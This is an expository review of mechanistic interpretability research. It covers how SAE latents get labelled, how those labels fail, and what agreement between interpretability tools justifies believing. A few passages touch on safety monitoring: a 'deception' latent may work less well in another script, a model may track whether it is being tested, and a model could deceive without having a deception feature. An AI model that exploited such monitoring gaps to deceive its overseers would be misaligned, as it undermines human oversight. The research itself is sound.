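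A network can also have several pathways that would each be enough to produce the same behaviour, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls overdetermination. Finding one does not rule out the others. The paper recommends more targeted interventions, which could distinguish between explanations that fit the original result equally well. For the two coffee directions, a researcher could steer with each at the same small strength and measure all the changes in later layers, including those unrelated to coffee. Even then, the direction with fewer unrelated effects would only be the better of the two tested, and the model might still compute "coffee" from several smaller parts.

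## How the observer's own concepts enter the labels

An intervention tests a direction, but the direction's label comes from whoever named it. Ronge and colleagues found that a latent labelled "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff", so the label was wrong even though the direction had not changed. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that SAE training does not reward latents that people can understand. A person or a language model has to supply the meaning afterwards by looking at what a latent does and describing it.

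### From a direction to a name

Most automatic labelling goes through four steps:

1. Run the model on a large collection of text and record where the latent fires.
2. Collect the passages where it fires most strongly.
3. Show some of them to a language model and ask for a short description.
4. Score the description by how well it predicts the latent's activity on other text.

According to *Circuit Insights* (2025), the labels on Neuronpedia, a public directory of latents, seem to come from a method that shows the labeller each token with the latent's activation strength on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 10. Another method keeps the 1,000 strongest activations for each latent and shows the labeller 15 of them. In the Anthropic procedure that Ronge and colleagues quote, a language model uses the description to predict the latent's activations on other samples, and the description's score is the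 correlation between predicted and actual activations.

Each step of labelling can add a concept that the latent does not represent. The collection of text limits which patterns can appear, and the passages that activate the latent most strongly may be unlike the others that activate it. The labeller can describe the passages only in its own vocabulary. A description can score well if it predicts when the latent fires, even if it describes something that merely tends to occur alongside the cause.

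### One neuron, three meanings

The effect of the choice of text on labels was clear before anyone applied SAEs to language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the meaning of single neurons in BERT's last layer. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with a date and described historical events. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. A researcher who used only one of these datasets would have had a convincing label for the neuron.

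The group then showed annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them how each set was chosen. Some sets came from the top of a neuron's range, some from the top of a random direction, and some were random sentences. Two annotators judged each set.

| Source of the ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Neurons | 80% |
| Random directions | 82% |
| Random sentences | 14% |

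Each BERT neuron showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. Random directions did as well as neurons at producing patterns, so a clear pattern was no evidence that BERT used a neuron for the concept the pattern suggested.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by the layout of the activation space. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction are likely to be neighbours and to have something in common. But each dataset occupies its own part of the space and has different sentences at its edge. Some of the patterns probably came from the annotators, one of whom reported an average of 0.56 patterns per set and another 1.6.

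Some directions kept their meaning. For 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, the word became either steadily more common or steadily less common along the neuron's range in all four datasets. By chance, this would happen for about 1 pair in 60 in one dataset, and about 1 in 13 million in four independent datasets. But the words that did this most often were common ones like "can" and "is", which an annotator looking for a topic would probably overlook.

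### Labels that are too broad

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses a small example to show how a score can favour the wrong label. Six pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron fires on the first three. Recall is the share of pictures activating the neuron that fit the label. Precision is the share of pictures fitting the label that activate the neuron. Overlap is the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either.

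| Label | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Asking people whether a label fits the strongest examples measures only recall, so "animal" does as well as "pet".

They then tested 18 scores on neurons and other units whose correct concept they knew or could estimate. In one test, they made the concept too broad by doubling the number of inputs labeled with it, choosing the added inputs at random. A useful score should fall, but recall never did. Correlation fell for 99.9% of units when calculated on a fair sample of inputs, but for only 60% when half the sample came from the strongest activations. Bricken and colleagues had used that kind of mixed sample to score their SAE latents. Only five of the 18 scores passed both this test and a similar one for labels that are too narrow.

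Rare concepts make the problem worse. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a unit that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label covering every "stop" still got a high score. Suppose 1,000 passages in a million contain "stop" and the unit fires on 100 of them. The broad label is wrong about the other 900. But a test with 100 activating passages and 100 random others would include, on average, only 0.09 of those 900, so the label would usually get a perfect score.

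Overly broad labels are common. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) checked its automatic descriptions against exact text-search patterns. About half were practically perfect, with F1 scores of at least 0.995, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. The paper also describes how a dataset can hide this error. If a latent fires on "Tom" only after "Hello", and "Tom" never appears anywhere else in the dataset, the label "Tom" will get a perfect score.

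### Weaker activations

A label based on the examples that activate a neuron most strongly may also fail to describe the weaker ones. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that different concepts tend to activate the same neuron at different average strengths, and proposes assigning concepts to ranges of activation rather than whole neurons. If so, someone who looks only at the strongest activations would find one concept and miss the others.

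Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested labels over the full range of neuron activity in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*. They paid people to mark which pictures contained a labelled concept, and compared five labelling methods on 100 neurons from each of two image models. The average correlation between the concept and the neuron's activity ranged from 0.12 to 0.19 across the methods. The best method was the only one designed to fit the full range.

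These figures probably understate the labels' quality, because the raters were wrong about 13% of the time. If 10 pictures in 1,000 contain a concept, that error rate produces about 129 false sightings, far more than the true ones. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but an automatic check of the same methods, without human raters, still gave somewhat higher correlations of 0.10 to 0.30. They also suspect that labels based on strong examples would work better for SAE latents, which tend to have fewer meanings than neurons. The study shows that such labels can miss much of a neuron's behaviour, but its figures don't apply to SAEs.

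### The same meaning in another alphabet

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested labels of SAE latents on Gemma 3 27B using Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. A fixed rule converts one alphabet into the other, so a sentence can change script and keep the same words. Karne selected latents that fired on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version of it, and whose labels described content. The table shows how often these latents failed to fire on other versions of the same sentence.

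| Version | Layer 16 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian, original wording | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21.3% | 34.6% |

One latent labelled "political leaders" fired on every version of a sentence about a leader addressing developing countries, except the one in Serbian Cyrillic. Labels from Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash Lite gave the same overall pattern.

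The comparison between English and Serbian is a little unfair, since Karne chose latents that had already fired on the English and Russian versions. The comparison between the two Serbian alphabets doesn't have this problem. Karne also recorded only the latents active on a sentence's last token, so a latent could have fired earlier and still counted as a miss. Another latent may have fired in its place, as the "lion" latent does for words starting with L. When Karne dropped the requirement that labels describe content, the failure rates hardly changed. The gap therefore seems to come from the latents themselves, and the labels don't reflect it. Someone using a "deception" latent to monitor a model couldn't tell from its name that it might work less well in Serbian.

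### Do labellers agree?

People often disagree about what a direction means. In the study that divided activation space into regions, Shafran and colleagues had several people judge 58 of the local directions. The average agreement between two people was 0.29 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If two people would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.29 means they agreed on about 65% of cases. A language model agreed with the people somewhat more, at 0.44, and on another task it matched every person perfectly.

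Evaluators agree more on whether a latent has any pattern at all. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) used the intruder test, where evaluators pick the odd one out without having to name the pattern. Across 56 latents, human and language model accuracy correlated at between 0.64 and 0.84.

Similar labels for the same latent can receive very different scores. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) describes a latent in Pythia-160M that a language model labelled five times from different samples of the same text. All five labels concerned formal or technical writing, but their scores for predicting the latent's activations ranged from −0.32 to 0.71. The lowest-scoring label was "Academic paper sections like Abstract and Introduction" and the highest-scoring was "Technical questions or discussions, often from forums". For another latent, all five labels described algebraic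 equations in nearly the same words, yet the scores varied over almost the full range. A single score is therefore weak evidence that one wording is better than another. *FADE* (2025) also found that single scores can mislead, and proposes four separate measures, including one of the latent's effect on the model's output.

### One name for 101 latents

Two latents can also have the same accurate label and still differ. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) analysed 722 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M that researchers had labelled by hand. The researchers had used only 235 different labels, and they applied "plural nouns" to 101 of the latents. Their notes show that some of these 101 were active mainly in algebra, others in scientific text and others in several languages.

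McCann measured how much a label narrows down the choice of latent. Identifying one latent out of 722 takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5, bits of information. A label that covers m latents leaves log₂ m of those bits unknown. The average over all the latents is 2.85 bits, equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely latents. The usual scores can't detect this ambiguity because they measure how well a label predicts one latent's activity, not whether it would predict another's equally well. McCann proposes testing each label on passages that activate its latent but not a similar one, and on passages that activate the similar one but not its own.

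Some of the repetition is harmless, because a model may need to carry the information that a noun is plural through many layers, and several latents could then correctly have the same label. Many of the labels concern singular and plural grammar, so this collection probably has more repeated labels than a random sample would. But a claim that a model uses "the plural noun feature" is still ambiguous if dozens of latents have that label.

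### False or only selective?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the best explanation of a model depends on the interpreter. It is theory-laden because it depends on the concepts and expectations the interpreter starts with, and value-laden because it depends on what the interpreter wants to do with it. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly towards a topic can accept a less precise explanation than someone who has to guarantee that the model is safe.

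A label can still be false. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that a trained network has an internal structure, and that an explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer. On this view, the interpreter's purposes affect which accurate description is most useful, but not whether a description is accurate. "Animal" is a false label for a neuron that fires only on pets, because it implies that the neuron will also fire on bears. "Plural nouns" can be a true label for a latent that fires on plural nouns in algebra, as long as nobody takes it to mean *all* plural nouns. Most of the labels described here are selective in this way, and become false if read as complete.

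Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026, use two copies of a language model. One turns an activation into a few fragments of English, and the other turns the English back into an activation. Training rewards a close match to the original. For three Claude models, the reconstructions explained about 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations. Šekrst and Geld object that the text only has to identify the activation, not describe it accurately. If the first copy always wrote "harvest" where "arithmetic" would be accurate, the second could learn this code and rebuild the activations just as well.

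To discourage unreadable codes, the developers first train the system on summaries written by Claude, then penalise departures from that style. This keeps the English fluent but not necessarily accurate. For example, one output describes a model's belief that somebody is testing it. Anthropic's experiments support the view that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld accept this but point out that a state representing artificial-sounding prompts or a benchmark's format would have passed the same experiments. Calling the state a "belief" therefore goes beyond the evidence.

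Other outputs have better support. When Claude was about to finish a rhyming couplet, the text indicated a plan to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, converted both versions into activations and steered the model with the difference between them. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

### Concepts without a name

A labeller can't supply a concept it doesn't have. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that people could learn some of a model's unfamiliar concepts with effort or a good explanation. They call concepts that people could never understand "alien concepts", and interpretability can't fully explain a model that relies heavily on them. They propose a principle of explanatory optimism, which in its weak form holds that people can understand most of a model's important behaviour. They give no argument that the principle is true,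 and call for others to state it precisely and prove it.

Common ways of cleaning up labels could hide unfamiliar concepts. *BehaviorBox* (2025), a method for finding differences between language models, discards a latent if its examples don't form a coherent group or nobody can correct its label. The filter in *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) gives low marks to vague labels and rejects latents that seem to mix unrelated meanings. These rules make sense for producing a clean list, but a latent for an unfamiliar concept might look just like a meaningless one. Removing both would make the model's concepts seem more like ours than they are.

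Researchers can use the intruder test to look for latents that represent something people have no word for, because the test doesn't require a name. A latent is a candidate if evaluators can reliably tell which passages belong together but nobody can write a description that predicts new ones. It could also be an artifact with a consistent pattern, so researchers would still need to test whether the model uses it.

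Researchers have tried to teach people such concepts. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a chess program stronger than any human, and showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated them. The grandmasters then got better at solving positions of the same kind, although the concepts had no established names. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point to a follow-up paper by Ayonrinde on teaching people machine concepts more generally.

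John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim proposed in 2025 that people and models should share newly invented words. They taught a language model one new word for answers of a certain length and another for more varied answers, and could then control its answers by using these words in prompts. Both words stood for ideas people already had, so the experiment did not show that people can learn an unfamiliar concept from a model this way.

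## What agreement and disagreement between tools justify believing

Agreement between tools can be strong evidence for a claim, no evidence at all, or in some cases evidence against it. Researchers often treat a concept as real when several tools find it and as doubtful when only one does, a kind of reasoning that philosophers of science have studied for decades.

### The robustness argument

The biologist Richard Levins worked with mathematical models that all contained false simplifications. Levins's solution was to trust the results that models with different simplifications had in common: "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, extended this idea to instruments, experiments and whole theories, and described it as four steps:

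1. Collect several independent ways of detecting or deriving something.
2. Look for what stays the same across them.
3. Work out how far the agreement extends and what it depends on.
4. Explain the cases where it breaks down.

If three methods are each wrong with probability 0.3 and their errors are independent, the probability that all three are wrong is 0.3³, or 0.027. But researchers can easily assume independence where there is none. Wimsatt's example is group selection, meaning natural selection between groups of organisms. Biologists had published twelve mathematical models of it, and almost all predicted that it would rarely matter. Then Michael Wade ran experiments on flour beetles and found that group selection could overpower individual selection.

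Wade reexamined the models and found five unrealistic assumptions that many of them shared. Each assumption made group selection look weaker, and every model contained at least three. Some of the modellers were sympathetic to group selection, so a common prejudice against it doesn't explain the error. Wimsatt blames their shared habits of simplification.

### How much a second report adds

Suppose that a candidate concept has an even chance of being a real feature of the model. Each tool reports a real feature with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.3. After one report, the probability that the feature is real is

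(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.73

If a second tool with independent errors also reports it, the probability rises to

(0.5 × 0.8²) / (0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.3²) ≈ 0.88

If the two tools always give the same report, whether true or false, the second adds nothing and the probability that the feature is real stays at 0.73. If they make all their false reports together but find real features independently, both report a false feature with probability 0.3 and a real one with probability 0.64, and the probability that the feature is real falls to 0.68. Two reports are then weaker evidence than one, because one tool sometimes misses a real feature that the other finds, but they never disagree about a false one.

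Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, show that two pieces of evidence can each support a hypothesis but together count against it, even when they come from unrelated techniques. In their example, half the suspects in a murder are from La Jolla, and the killer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Among the La Jolla suspects, 60% have blond hair and 60% have type A blood, compared with 40% of the others for each trait. Each clue alone therefore raises the probability that the killer is from La Jolla. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together reduce that probability from a half to a third.

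Researchers can be sure that agreement between tools helps show a feature is real only if the tools' reports are independent both when the feature is real and when it isn't. Stegenga and Menon think that scientists can rarely be certain of this. Even then, they stress, agreement only raises the probability that the feature exists, and the increase may be far too small to justify believing that it does. Schupbach, another philosopher of science, considers such definitions of independence unsatisfactory and prefers an account based on explanation. In that spirit, a researcher can ask which other explanations of the first tool's report a second tool could rule out.

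A weakness shared by several lines of evidence doesn't make their conclusion false. In 1944 Avery, MacLeod and McCarty reported six kinds of evidence that the substance carrying hereditary traits between bacteria was DNA. All six used the same purified sample, and critics pointed out that it might contain up to 5% protein that the tests couldn't detect. Stegenga and Menon compare this with the mesosome, where the evidence also shared a preparation step. The critics of the DNA work were right about the weakness, but biologists later accepted its conclusion. Shared assumptions are harmless if they are well established, so two microscopes don't need to rely on different theories of light.

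### Agreement among sparse autoencoders

All the common variants of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) assume linearity and sparsity, which are much less well established than optics. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* describes the risk of overlapping assumptions in scientific modelling. If simplifying assumptions depend on each other, they can cause similar errors, and modellers can keep deriving a false result.

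The earlier example extends to runs that differ only in their seed. Suppose that for 20% of false candidates, the sparsity penalty produces a latent in every run. For the other 80%, each run independently has a 12.5% chance of producing one by accident. A single run then still produces a latent for a given false candidate with probability 0.3. Suppose also that 80% of real features appear in every run and the rest in none.

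| Who reports the feature | Probability that it is real |
|---|---|
| One SAE | 0.73 |
| Two SAEs with different seeds | 0.79 |
| Any number of SAEs | At most 0.80 |
| Two tools with independent errors | 0.88 |
| Very many SAEs and one independent tool | 0.91 |

These numbers are invented, but in any such example, running more seeds rules out results that depend on the seed without removing errors caused by the penalty. So after a few runs, a researcher learns more from using one different tool than from training another hundred SAEs.

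Whether two tools count as different depends on the claim being tested. Independent component analysis (ICA) has no sparsity penalty, so it can help check whether a gap in a latent's activity comes from that penalty. But ICA also assumes that features lie along straight lines, so it can't independently support that claim. Agreement between similar tools can also come from the model itself. For example, many of the latents that reappear across TopK transcoders are close copies of the model's neurons.

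### What disagreement can mean

If one tool reports a feature and a second, independent tool doesn't, the probability in the example falls from 0.73 to 0.43, provided the second tool could have found the feature. If that tool can't detect features of that kind, the missing report is not evidence, and the probability stays at 0.73.

Disagreement between tools has at least three possible explanations: one tool is wrong, both give valid descriptions of the same thing, or they detect different things. Wimsatt sees such mismatches as a chance to learn about both the object and the instruments, because if two instruments are detecting the same object, any difference between their results must come from the instruments. How much researchers learn depends on how much they already know.

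To show that one tool is wrong, researchers need a specific explanation of how the error arises and a way to test that explanation, as they had for the latents wrongly identified as "chat-only".

If both descriptions are valid, each should translate into the other without loss, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do, and both should predict the same effects for every intervention. If one predicts the effects of new interventions better, they aren't equivalent, however well both reconstruct the activations.

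If the tools detect different things, each should still find its own candidates after researchers remove the other tool's candidates from the activations. This test would be useful for the narrow SAE latents and broad ICA topics found in the same sentence. If the ICA topic disappears when the narrow latents are removed, it was probably a blend of them. Researchers could also plant narrow and broad features in artificial data and check whether each tool recovers a different kind.

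A single experiment may not be enough to choose between explanations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from neuroscience. When a mouse prepares to move, both halves of its brain show activity that predicts the movement. Each half might produce this activity by itself, the two might hold it redundantly, or they might depend on each other. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity recovered quickly, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. Together, these results suggest that either half can hold the movement plan and restore it in the other.

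Disagreement between runs can also make researchers throw away something real. Wimsatt describes how scientists combined many pictures of Mars to average out the noise. Mars's moon Deimos disappeared from the result because it was in a different place in each picture. They knew to change the program to recover it only because they were already aware that the moon existed. A researcher who keeps only the latents that appear in every run may lose rare features in the same way, without knowing there is anything to recover.

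### Is there one true set of features?

Some researchers think that the tools disagree because they are imperfect, and that the model has a single set of features waiting to be found. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make a strong case for this view. They assume that a model builds every activation from a list of M features, using at most K at a time, and that each feature's strength can be worked out from the activation. They also assume that the features occur in rich enough combinations. They then prove the following about any other dictionary that describes every activation exactly and is well-behaved enough for its latents' strengths to be recoverable:

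- If it also has M latents and uses at most K at a time, it is the same dictionary in a different order.
- It can't manage with fewer than K latents at a time.
- If it has fewer than M latents in total, some activations need at least 2K of them.

They illustrate the idea with vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might invent the word "sidewalktree". But to mention a tree on its own, that person would need two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more economical.

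Real SAEs may have far fewer latents than the model has features. Peng and colleagues prove that, under further conditions, a smaller dictionary with the right sparsity approximately recovers the features most common in its training data, and that larger ones recover more. This would explain why dictionaries differ even if the model's features are fixed. They tested predictions from this result on two embedding models, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents.

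In SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents, about 70% of the latents had matches in all five larger sizes. Between SAEs trained on different kinds of text, 26–59% of latents matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis (PCA). Some latents for general concepts disappeared in medium-sized SAEs but came back in larger ones, which is surprising because Chanin and colleagues had found more absorption in larger SAEs. One possible reason is that the theory limits how many latents can be active but doesn't penalise using two where one would do.

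These results are good evidence that the differences between dictionaries are less arbitrary than they look, but weaker evidence that the theory is true of language models in general. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't establish its own starting assumption, and that such a strong conclusion could even be a reason to doubt that assumption. An embedding model also turns a whole text into one list of numbers, so the results may not carry over to the activations inside a model that writes text. The matching SAEs also had much in common, although the comparison with PCA shows that a high match rate isn't automatic.

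Stable latents could also describe the text rather than the model. *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features...* gives the example of a model whose training data didn't include Wikipedia. An SAE trained on that model's activations on Wikipedia pages might still produce a latent for Wikipedia's citation style, even though the model has no dedicated direction for it. The essay proposes mixing five SAE directions with five invented ones that have similar properties, then seeing whether anyone can pick out the SAE directions without using the dataset. Success would show that the model treats those directions differently from the invented ones.

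Even a correct list of features might leave out much of what a model does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system can follow a rule without containing anything that stands for the rule. A chess program may choose a move by searching thousands of later positions, without any part of its internal state representing a reason for the choice. A model might also keep a running count of the steps in a calculation. That count would affect the model's output but wouldn't correspond to any property of the text, so a labeller reading passages would have trouble recognising it.

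There is good evidence that models represent some concepts as directions, and these objections don't count against the existence of features. But they are a serious problem for any plan to show that a model is safe by listing all its features and checking each one, because a model could deceive people without having a feature for deception.

### Useful descriptions that are not unique

Paulo and Belrose concluded more modestly from their seed tests that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations, and that others may be just as good. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) support this view in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* by questioning the assumption that a network has "One True Decomposition". Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without asking which level is the real one, and the best level depends on what they want to explain. On this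 view, the splitting of latents in larger dictionaries is a problem only for researchers who expect a single correct decomposition.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) applies van Fraassen's philosophy to SAEs. On this view, a researcher can use latents to predict and control a model without claiming that they are the model's real concepts. The paper adds that the researcher must be honest about what the tools actually deliver.

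The comparison with biology works better for dictionaries of different sizes than for dictionaries trained from different seeds. A description of a nerve cell and a description of the channels in its membrane fit together because the channels explain how the cell fires. Two dictionaries of the same size needn't explain each other. A pluralist can reply that a flat surface has no preferred pair of axes, so two dictionaries that use different axes can both be right. This reply works if the dictionaries cover the same surface, which researchers have to check. A pluralist should still reject false claims, such as the claim that chat training had created thousands of new concepts, which was wrong for every purpose.

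Williams and colleagues also distinguish two meanings of "feature". The word can refer to a *vehicle*, the part of the model's activity that carries information, or to its *content*, what the information is about. If two tools each find a direction labeled "legal citation" but the directions are perpendicular, the tools agree on the content and disagree on the vehicle. Researchers may be unable to settle whether the tools have found the same feature until they say which meaning they are using.

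Work by philosophers has already changed experiments. Some researchers had trained probes to read a language model's "beliefs" from its activations. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed that the probes failed to generalise, and argued that a state isn't a belief unless the system uses it. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark responded with new datasets and with interventions to test whether the model used the information.

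### Stable structure above single latents

Another view is that the tools are right about larger structures even when they disagree about single latents. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents from different runs covered similar subspaces, and Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs preserved the relationships between points along a curve. Hu and colleagues conclude from such cases that researchers should treat the choice of what to study, whether a neuron, a latent or a subspace, as a hypothesis that the evidence can overturn. In one study of the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still read task information from the activity of many neurons after excluding every neuron individually selective for it, so looking only for selective neurons would have missed the information in the rest.

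Wimsatt's account of levels helps explain why larger structures may be more stable. Many small-scale arrangements can correspond to one large-scale state, so most small-scale changes don't affect it. A gas can stay at the same temperature while all its molecules change speed.

But a vague claim can easily be stable. The entire activation space is the same in every run, and knowing this doesn't help researchers identify concepts. The subspace of unstable latents in GPT-2 was also very large. A claim about a group of latents is more convincing if the group is small and the claim predicts something new. The circle of weekdays meets this standard better than the GPT-2 subspace does.

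### Consistency as a goal

Song and colleagues are more optimistic about single latents. They argue that researchers have given up on consistency too early and should measure it routinely. In one artificial test, they planted 16 features in eight dimensions, with at most three active at a time. TopK SAEs recovered them with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard SAEs. They add that if latents stay the same from run to run, researchers can reuse labels instead of starting again with each new dictionary.

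They accept that exploratory work can rely on a single run, but think that claims about safety or causes need a measured level of stability. They reply to those who care more about larger mechanisms that a mechanism built from shifting parts is hard to verify. Hu and colleagues point to contrary evidence that some algorithms in language models stay much the same during training even though the components that carry them out change.

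A low consistency score can mean that the dictionary is too small. When Song and colleagues gave SAEs only 80 latents for 800 planted features, the average similarity between runs was 0.60. A researcher could also get a perfect score by fixing the same arbitrary directions in every run. It therefore makes sense to require consistency for a claim about a particular latent, but not to maximise it by itself.

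### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a statistical estimate, which researchers should judge by how well it answers a stated set of questions. The researcher has to specify the questions, the kinds of explanation allowed and a measure of error. The score of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average over questions q of D(the model's answer to q, e's answer to q)

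where D measures how far apart the two answers are. If even the best explanation scores badly, the permitted kind is unsuitable. If several different explanations tie for the best score, the researcher should report all of them and not pick one arbitrarily. Asking more questions can break the tie, for example by covering the side effects of two directions that both make a model write about coffee.

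Someone can accept this approach and still believe that the model has a true set of features. The paper argues that people who believe this need the same test, because they can't claim to have found the true set while rival explanations fit equally well. It also argues that usefulness is not enough. A tool can do well on a practical benchmark and still do no better than it would on a random network.

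Researchers could choose questions that favour the explanation they like, so the paper says they must state their choice and let others see what they assumed. If some explanation answers every question perfectly, dropping awkward questions cannot make an explanation unique, because it can only add to the explanations that answer all the remaining questions. Limiting the kinds of explanation allowed can leave only one, but researchers have then assumed that limit rather than discovered it.
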